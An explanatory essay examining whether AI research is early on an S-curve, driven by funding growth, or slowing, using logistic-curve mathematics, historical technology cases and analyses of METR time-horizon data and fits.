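# Where AI research sits on the S-curve: early gains, funding-driven acceleration or slowing breakthroughs

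## What an S-curve is, and three readings of where AI research stands

An S-curve describes improvement that starts slowly, speeds up, then slows as it nears a ceiling. Engineers and economists use it to describe how technologies mature. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where AI research now stands on the curve. One view is that the field is still low on the curve and that easy gains remain. Another is that the present pace depends on unusually high spending by companies and will slow when that spending stops growing. A third is that large new ideas are already becoming rarer.

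Researchers who build AI systems are unsure too. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the pace of the past decade might continue until at least 2030, but that progress under the current approach could equally reach its natural limits by then.

### The logistic equation

The usual model of an S-curve is the logistic function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches it by starting from exponential growth, where the pace of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, and subtracting a term that is tiny at first:

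$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

Here $A$ is performance, $t$ is time and $K$ is the ceiling. The growth rate $k$ is the proportional rate at which performance would grow if there were no ceiling, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling still to be won. Solving the equation gives the S shape, where $t_0$ is the moment at which performance reaches half the ceiling:

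$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the growth rate is 1 per year. At a performance of 1, the pace of improvement is 0.99 points a year. At 10 it is 9 points a year, at 50 it is 25, and at 90 it is 9 again. The pace peaks at half the ceiling. This is the inflection point, where the pace stops rising and starts to fall. Performance keeps rising, and half of the total improvement comes after this point.

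Near the bottom, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, so the inflection point is hard to locate from early data. Whether growth is slowing also depends on the unit. If performance follows a logistic curve, the growth of its logarithm slows from the start, and the logarithm has no inflection point. AI capability has no natural unit, so two people can agree on every fact about the models and still disagree about whether progress has begun to slow.

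### Time, effort and adoption

People use "S-curve" for at least three graphs. One, the adoption curve, shows how many people use a product. RMI, an energy research organisation, describes it as slow uptake, then a rapid rise, then flattening as the market fills up. Adoption can climb for years after engineers have stopped improving a product, so we can learn little about the state of AI research by counting AI users. The dispute over AI research concerns the other two graphs, which plot performance against time and against cumulative effort.

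The version with effort on the horizontal axis comes from Richard Foster, a management consultant who set it out in 1986. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, explain his reasoning. Early work on a technology goes into learning and dead ends, so measured performance hardly moves. Then firms start to exploit what they have learned, and each unit of research spending buys a lot. Eventually the technology nears some physical or architectural limit and each unit buys less. (Management writers often use "inflection point" for the start of the steep stretch. In the mathematical sense it is the middle of it.)

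The choice between plotting progress against time or against effort matters most when effort is growing quickly. A technology can be well into diminishing returns per dollar and still improve faster every year, because spending is rising so quickly.

Oil refining is one of the few cases with usable cost figures. Ayres's *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987) takes them from an older study of "cracking", the process that breaks heavy oil into petrol. The first cracking process, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop and doubled the petrol yield of a barrel of crude. The next three cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and improved on their predecessors' performance by 21.7%, 35.3% and 25.3%. Returns fell unevenly, with most of the drop between the first process and the second. The cost of each percentage point of improvement then held steady at a little over $300,000 before nearly doubling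 for the last process, in 1942, after which performance did not improve again.

Ayres compares the pattern to a land rush. A breakthrough opens new territory. Exploring it becomes more rewarding at first, because early arrivals build up shared knowledge and tools, and then less rewarding as they take the best spots.

### How a new method starts a fresh curve

When progress with one method slows, another method may take over. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about forecasting AI, gives the example of the air speed record, which breaks down into three or four generations of technology. Propeller aircraft went from 275 km/h in 1920 to 709 km/h in 1934, then gained only another 46 km/h by 1939. Even in 2017, a piston-engined aircraft reached only 855 km/h in level flight. Jets had passed that speed by 1945, when a Gloster Meteor set the first official post-war record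 at 976 km/h, and in 1956 a single British flight raised the record by about 500 km/h. Progress with jets then slowed too. The record rose by only about 200 km/h between 1965 and 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,530 km/h, and nobody has broken that record since.

Astral Codex Ten credits that last stretch to ramjets, engines that use the aircraft's own speed to compress incoming air. But the SR-71 flew on turbojets, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Pratt & Whitney J58 Turbojet* page, though at high speed they fed some air straight to the afterburner and behaved partly like ramjets. The 3,530 km/h ceiling also applies to only one class of machine. A rocket plane, the X-15, had already flown at 7,274 km/h in 1967, but rockets do not count for this record. Astral Codex Ten attributes the ceiling partly to money, because no one had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

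Experts have often been wrong about where a curve will flatten. Clayton Christensen, a scholar of innovation at Harvard, examined the components of computer disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Individual components followed S-curves, but the curve for an established component flattened at a much higher level in some firms than in others. Christensen suggested that the forecast itself could cause the flattening, because a firm that believes a technology is nearly exhausted stops working on it.

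Gans and colleagues go further and treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depend on strategy. They compare two electric car companies that both bet on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place designed its business around existing batteries, with stations where drivers could swap them, and collapsed in 2013. Tesla spent longer improving the technology, and battery costs fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Two companies are weak evidence for a general theory, but the example shows why a technology can keep improving even when a product built on it stalls.

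Computer chess is an example from AI. Ayres wrote in 1987 that the best chess programs were still clearly inferior to the best humans, that their progress had slowed, and that nobody would predict anymore when they would catch up. Ten years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### What counts as AI research

Most AI research now concerns language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before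 answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent example.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Genewein and colleagues, it has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade for the largest training runs. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods, which let developers reach a given capability with less computing power. Researchers mostly measure capability with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

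"AI research" can mean one method, such as pretraining; the whole language-model approach, which combines several methods; or the entire field, including approaches nobody has thought of yet. Each may be at a different point on its own S-curve.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) treat a language model's ability as the product of two separate S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. Their data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and measure each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In their February 2026 fit, the base curve had passed its inflection point but the reasoning curve had not. They present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a forecast, and the inflection dates depend heavily on the choice of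 curve.

The mathematics behind their model is valid regardless of the dates. When technologies multiply each other's effects, their growth rates add. If two components each grow at 50% a year, continuously compounded, the whole grows at 100% a year. When one flattens, the whole still grows at 50%, and it stops growing only when the other flattens too. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. The total grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and plateaus after the last inflection point. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new S-curves, and Ge and colleagues say that METR's trend line amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming.

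The field as a whole has restarted in this way before. IBM researchers began work on translating between English and Russian in the mid-1950s, and three decades later Ayres reported that there was still no satisfactory program. Language models now translate routinely. An observer in 1987 could have been right that existing methods were nearly exhausted but badly wrong about the future of machine translation.

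### The three readings

All three readings concern what a unit of *research effort* yields. Research effort includes researchers' time, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, work by AI systems.

In the *early-stage reading*, AI research is low on its curve, and each unit of effort still produces at least as much progress as before. In the *funding-driven reading*, each unit of effort produces less progress than before, but spending has grown so fast that overall progress has not slowed. In the *slowing-breakthroughs reading*, major new ideas are becoming so much rarer that progress is slowing even as effort grows.

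To see how they differ, suppose effort doubles at each step, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, then stays at 8 for one more step. The pace of progress is effort multiplied by output per unit of effort.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Pace if output per unit stays at 1 (early-stage) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Pace if output per unit falls 30% a step (funding-driven) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
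| Pace if output per unit falls 60% a step (slowing breakthroughs) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

For the first four steps, progress accelerates under both the early-stage and funding-driven readings. When effort levels off at step 5, the early-stage pace holds at 8, while the funding-driven pace drops from 2.74 to 1.92. Before then, the only way to tell the two apart is to measure effort as well as progress and check whether progress has kept up with effort.

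The early-stage reading puts AI research before the inflection point, or on the straight stretch around it, on both the time graph and the effort graph. The funding-driven reading puts it past the inflection point on the effort graph but not yet on the time graph. The slowing-breakthroughs reading puts it past the inflection point on both. The boundary between the last two readings depends on how fast effort grows. If effort doubles at each step, progress accelerates as long as output per unit of effort falls by less than half. If effort grew by only 20% a step, a 30% fall in output per unit would slow progress.

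The drop at step 5 also depends on an assumption about why output per unit falls. Ord describes two effects that economists include in models of research. The *fishing-out effect* is that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. The *stepping-on-toes effect* is that twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The example assumes fishing out, which continues when effort stops growing. If stepping on toes were the only cause, output per unit would stop falling at step 5 and the pace would stay at 2.74. A funding plateau would then end the acceleration without causing a slump.

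Research effort can grow even when funding is flat. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, while investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. If investment stopped growing, each year's money would still buy more computing power than the year before, but the growth would be much slower. AI systems that take over research work could also add effort. Both would soften the drop that the funding-driven reading predicts, and might postpone it.

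The readings lead to different expectations for the evidence:

| Evidence | Early-stage | Funding-driven | Slowing breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in test scores | Steady or accelerating | Steady or accelerating until effort levels off | Slowing already |
| Contribution of computing power | Large, but better methods keep pace with the effort put into them | Large, and growing relative to better methods | Dominant, with few important new methods |
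| A halt in spending growth | Pace holds | Pace falls | An existing slowdown gets worse |
| Effort needed per advance | Flat or falling | Rising, but more slowly than total effort | Rising faster than total effort |
| Large new methods | As many per researcher as before | Fewer per researcher, but not fewer per year | Fewer per year |
| Parallel invention (the same idea found independently at about the same time) | Uncommon for the number of teams | More common as teams crowd together | Common, because few good ideas are left |
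| Estimates of the ideas remaining | Many within easy reach | Many, at rising cost | Few large ones |
| Reports from inside AI companies | More research work brings proportionate gains | More research work brings smaller gains per unit | More research work, slower progress |

Parallel invention is among the weakest of these rows. Ayres links it to opportunities that many people can see at once, and he says opportunities are greatest just after a breakthrough. A burst of simultaneous discoveries could therefore be a sign of a young field as easily as an old one.

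Counts of breakthroughs have a different weakness because they leave out small improvements. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency have come mostly from many small improvements and less from a few breakthroughs. Breakthroughs could therefore become rare for years while test scores kept rising. A falling count alone would not establish the slowing-breakthroughs reading, which also requires progress itself to slow.

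## Why early data cannot show where growth will bend

While growth is still speeding up, very different curves pass through the same data points, so fitting a logistic curve to AI's past progress cannot show where it sits on an S-curve or where growth will bend. The method works well for a process that is nearly finished.

### Curves that start alike

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period without limit. Compare it with two logistic curves that also start at 1 and grow at practically the same rate, but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. With the lower ceiling, the value after $n$ periods is

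$$A(n) = \frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 2^{-n}}$$

| Periods | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 8.0 | 31.9 | 126 | 250 | 929 | 2,906 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 | 7.9 | 31.0 | 114 | 204 | 506 | 804 |

After five doublings, the unlimited quantity is 32 and the one with the lower ceiling is about 31, a gap of 3%. After seven doublings, the gap is 11%. The inflection point comes near the tenth doubling, when the unlimited quantity is twice as large. At any moment, the logistic curve is below the exponential by a percentage almost equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. In data from the bottom 3% of the curve, the only sign of a ceiling is therefore a shortfall of at most about 3%.

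The date of the bend depends less on the ceiling than its height does. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doublings, or 20 months for a quantity that doubles every six months.

Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect a 3% gap. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The next version, Opus 4.6, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper ends are so uncertain because these models could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks that could show their limits. That month, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began warning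 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Earlier estimates were more precise, usually within a factor of two either way. Even at that precision, revealing a 3% gap would take roughly 500 independent measurements of models at the same level. After seven doublings, about 34 would be enough. At the inflection point, a single measurement could be barely enough, but the bend has already arrived by then.

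These figures are optimistic because they assume we already know how fast the quantity would grow without a ceiling. They also assume that errors average out, but errors in method may not. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that one choice, capping task lengths at eight hours, lowers the time horizon by 10–15%. An error of that size in the estimates for only the newest models could create a false bend or hide a real one.

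### How far off fitted ceilings can be

For *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran some 35,000 fits on simulated S-curves with random noise added. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true ceiling at a 90% confidence level.

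But half the curve means everything up to the inflection point. Someone asking whether AI has reached that point can't assume the data extend that far.

The errors grow quickly when less of the curve is available. *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) revisits the pair's simulations of data from the first 20% of a curve, where a 10% reduction in the fitted growth rate can accompany a doubling of the ceiling. A curve that climbs slightly faster and bends early runs through almost the same early points as one that climbs slightly slower and bends much later. METR cites this problem as one reason it does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons.

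Fitting programs also generally make an S-curve flatten too early and too low. Modis (2007) gave this warning in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, drawing on at least 15,000 fits to real data. Modis recommends running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even with that correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis replied to critics that this was within the expected error. A logistic curve fitted to accelerating AI data will therefore probably put the slowdown too soon.

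Even perfect data would not show where growth will bend. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth was already slowing. The model fitted past cases well, but it gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring the epidemic under control and a 74% chance that they would only slow it down. Cases peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March. When the researchers repeated the exercise with complete, noise-free data generated by the model itself, the data from the growth phase were still compatible with a wide range of futures.

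In the epidemic model, the curve bends both when the epidemic is about to peak and when it is settling into slower exponential growth. Similarly, a visible slowdown in AI might lead to a plateau, or only to slower growth that continues for years.

### How the choice of scale moves the bend

All of this assumes that people agree on what to plot. With AI they don't, and the choice can decide the answer.

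A percentage score has to flatten near 100. Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount each year, and a logistic function converts ability into a test score. The score could go from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 even though ability rises steadily. Taking logarithms, by contrast, makes explosive growth look steady because it turns an exponential curve into a straight line.

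A change of scale can even turn unlimited growth into an S-curve. Replacing each value $E$ in the "no ceiling" row of the table with $1000E/(E + 999)$ gives exactly the row with a ceiling of 1,000. The scores of the same series of AI models could double forever on one measure and follow a perfect S-curve on another, even though both measures would rank the models in the same order.

Modis ran into a version of this problem with Microsoft. A logistic curve fitted to the company's quarterly revenue gave a very different forecast from one fitted to its cumulative revenue. Modis preferred the cumulative fit and thought Microsoft might have filled about half of its niche, which would have put revenue near its peak. Microsoft's revenue has since grown several times over. Modis had allowed for a major change that would turn Microsoft into "a different species", and cloud computing may have been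 one. But with that exception, the forecast was useful only to someone who knew whether such a change was coming.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale is right for AI. To say that capability is growing exponentially or slowing, we need an *interval scale*, on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature is measured on this kind of scale, while test scores are not. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

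More elaborate measures have the same weakness. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The distance between scores depends on an assumed formula linking a model's ability to its benchmark results. Epoch uses a logistic function, but Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about equally well.

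The shape of the curve can depend on the measure even when progress is measured in hours, a real unit, as it is with time horizons. Lewis finds that on METR's tests, each additional 6 percentage points in the share of tasks completed goes with about one doubling of the time horizon, so progress that looks roughly linear in the share of tasks completed looks exponential in the time horizon. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the comparison with humans, because the time a person needs rises exponentially with task difficulty.

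Lewis also argues that treating hours as capability leads to absurd results. Opus 4.6 raised the time horizon from just under five hours to just under twelve. If capability were proportional to hours, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The example shows that "capability", as people ordinarily use the word, is not proportional to hours. But it is no evidence against exponential growth in the hours themselves, because anything that more than doubles in one step adds more than it had accumulated before, as a colony of bacteria routinely does.

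A change in the tests can also look like a change in the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning also came out around then. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate stronger from weaker models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make steady improvement look like acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since it also fits a real acceleration.

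The argument that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning one on which equal steps represent equal gains, is hard to fault. Without such a scale, "AI capability" in general has no inflection point that everyone could agree on, which removes part of the S-curve question. Whether a unit of research effort yields less than before also depends on the measure, so the early-stage reading could be right on one scale and the funding-driven reading on another.

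Other parts of the question can still be answered because they need only a ranking. If new models stop beating old ones on tests that still have room for higher scores, progress has stopped, whichever scale is used. Researchers can also measure how much computing power or working time it takes to reach a fixed score, since both have real units. And they can check whether a concrete quantity, such as revenue or the length of a software task, is flattening. Lewis thinks economic measures are probably the least bad.

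Even a concrete quantity depends on where people measure it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark tasks with real research work inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

### False calls of a slowdown

Forecasters have often predicted a bend that did not come. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, collected examples in May 2026. The United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline in birth rates in some countries was about to slow, but it continued at the same pace. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. Alexander's top example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data shortly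 before a new model departed from it.

Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail. A fair count would include slowdowns that forecasters predicted correctly and trends that they extrapolated too far. Some of the bends do arrive eventually. Alexander notes, for example, that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025. Modis's finding about low ceilings is a separate reason to expect false alarms, but only from people who fit logistic curves.

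### How long an unexplained trend should last

Alexander's first recommendation is to study the process behind a trend. Someone who knows how fast a virus spreads and how many people can catch it has more to go on than the shape of a curve. (This helps less than Alexander implies. Castro and colleagues had a model of exactly this kind and still could not date the peak.)

Alexander recommends *Lindy's law* for a process we don't understand at all. Under this rule, a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so by 2026 it had lasted seven years. The rule therefore implies about seven more years on average, with a 22% chance that the era ends within two.

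The 22% follows from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend ends within two years only if its total life is less than nine years, which means that more than 7/9 of it has passed. The chance of that is

$$1 - \frac{7}{9} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 22\%$$

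A trend that has lasted $a$ years has an $x/(a + x)$ chance of ending within $x$ more years. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 50% chance of ending within seven years and a 67% chance of ending within fourteen.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this argument famous. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, recounts how Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and estimated a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, but one success at 50% odds is very little evidence for the method.

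The answer also depends on what "on average" means. Alexander assumes a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance of a trend lasting beyond time $t$ is proportional to $1/t^{\alpha}$. The 22% figure requires $\alpha = 1$. In that case seven more years is the median, and the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, states the law in terms of the mean. If the mean remaining life equals the present age, $\alpha$ is 2, and the chance of an end within two years becomes

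$$1 - \left(\frac{7}{9}\right)^2 \approx 40\%$$

The forecast depends just as much on the trend's start date. Training compute has been growing rapidly for about a decade, and a ten-year-old trend has only a 17% chance of ending within two years. But Alexander also says that a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. If progress accelerated in 2024, as Epoch AI found, the trend was about two years old when Alexander wrote and had a 50% chance of changing again within two years, possibly by accelerating again.

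Caves's 2008 sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that both of the usual derivations are flawed and that nothing justifies using the rule indiscriminately. The problem is that "a random moment in its life" describes our position only before we learn the trend's age. Once we know the age, we also have to consider how long things of that kind usually last. Otherwise, the rule would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180.

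We are also probably not looking at AI at a random moment. People ask when the trend will end because progress has become dramatic and expensive, and both could be more common at some stages of a trend than at others.

Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress or accept Lindy's law as the default. But under that law the trend has only a one in three chance of lasting another fourteen years, so it gives little support to long extrapolations either. The law also leaves out what keeps the trend going. If the funding-driven reading is right, the pace depends on how long spending can keep growing, and companies' accounts and investment plans are a better guide to that than the number of years since 2019.

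## What fitted trends in AI test scores show

Fitted curves can show how fast AI has improved so far, but they cannot predict when a slowdown will begin. Progress on programming and mathematics tests sped up in 2024, and the latest figures show no sign of slowing. METR's time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026.

### How METR computes a time horizon

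The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. (For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, and one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average.) METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable human times. The original 170 tasks ranged from small pieces of software work to research problems meant to take an expert about eight hours.

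METR then runs an AI model on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic function to the successes and failures. Here the function has nothing to do with progress over time. It describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as $t$ increases. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

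Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The fitted curve gives the model a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task.

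METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their time horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line, which represents exponential growth. If the natural logarithm of the time horizon rises by $b$ a month, the time horizon doubles every $\ln 2 / b$ months.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. METR says AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people who are new to the project, so someone who knows the code would probably finish a "two-hour task" in less than two hours.

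### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time have been shorter. Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate figures for 2024 and the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of a later version of METR's data, puts the doubling time at about four months. The latest figure is in METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

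| Estimate | Data | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* | METR's second set of tasks | about 4 months | 8 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Up to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

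If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from one hour in March 2025, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached 27 hours.

Some of the apparent acceleration could come from changes to the test. The second version, Time Horizon 1.1, added more long tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026). METR did not re-test the models from before 2023, so the old and new growth rates are not directly comparable over the whole period. METR also found that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Tasks longer than eight hours matter most for the newest models, but METR had timed people on only 5 of these 31 tasks, and the other 26 lengths were estimates.

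The post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) examined how much errors in the human times could matter. The time horizons were sensitive to these errors. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

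Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, and the public data cannot rule this out. Those people would finish faster, making long tasks look shorter than they are, so the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate.

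In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error of this kind, which had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of one doubling. It is small compared with the more than ten doublings since 2019, but it matters more for a trend fitted to a single year.

Difficulty for AI may not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

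Fithian's result makes the acceleration in time horizons after 2024 harder to dismiss. Leading models crossed the easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024. If their ability had grown steadily, their time horizons would have risen quickly in those years and more slowly afterwards, but growth sped up instead.

The November update also included work that a computer cannot easily grade, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks are too new to show a long trend, so the results are better evidence of how good AI judgment is now than of how fast it is improving.

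### An S-curve fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues set out to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had reported a logistic fit with an inflection point far in the future.

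This date also implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. According to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the record-setting models on either side of the date were OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, with 1 hour 50 minutes. A curve whose halfway point falls between those two values would level off at roughly three and a half hours.

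In December 2025, METR had already published a time horizon above that level, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but that model is not among the 15 models. This measurement alone could not have settled the matter, because its wide confidence interval extended well below that level. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After the March correction, that model's time horizon was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5 hours, was above the implied ceiling.

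The choice of scale is a big reason the inflection point comes so early. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to raw time and minimised the squared errors, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. Suppose a curve predicts double the true time horizon for two models, one with a true horizon of 2 minutes and the other 2 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are equal. In raw time, they are 2 minutes and 120 minutes, and after squaring, the second counts 3,600 times as much.

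Five of the 15 models came out in 2025, and these five largely determine the curve when it is fitted to raw time horizons. Their time horizons rose in a fairly straight line. GPT-5, released in August, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 45 minutes longer than that of o3, released in April. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so the fit put that point in the middle of these models.

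The errors in METR's measurements favour fitting the logarithm of the time horizon rather than the horizon in hours. Ordinary least squares works best when every measurement has an error of about the same size, and METR's errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon. An uncertainty of a factor of two is a couple of minutes for an early model and several hours for a recent one. Someone who cares about hours of work might still have reason to fit hours.

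Ge and colleagues wrote their two-part model, the product of a base curve and a reasoning curve, as:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, B(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2 R(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $B$ is the ability of the base model and $R$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each effect. With logistic curves for $B$ and $R$, the inflection points came out as 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. They also tried exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made of joined polynomials, and reported how far each fit was from the measured time horizons:

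| Fit | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18, assuming the unit is minutes, the only one that makes sense for these models.

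The table cannot rank the fits, although it appears to favour the S-curve clearly. The single logistic curve had an advantage because it was fitted by minimising the same error that the table reports. METR's curve was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm, and the two-part models by maximising the probability of the success rates on individual tasks. The exponential two-part model could have matched METR's curve almost exactly with $\gamma_2$ close to zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large. All the errors were also measured on the data used for fitting, which favours models with more adjustable parameters. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the comparison unfair.

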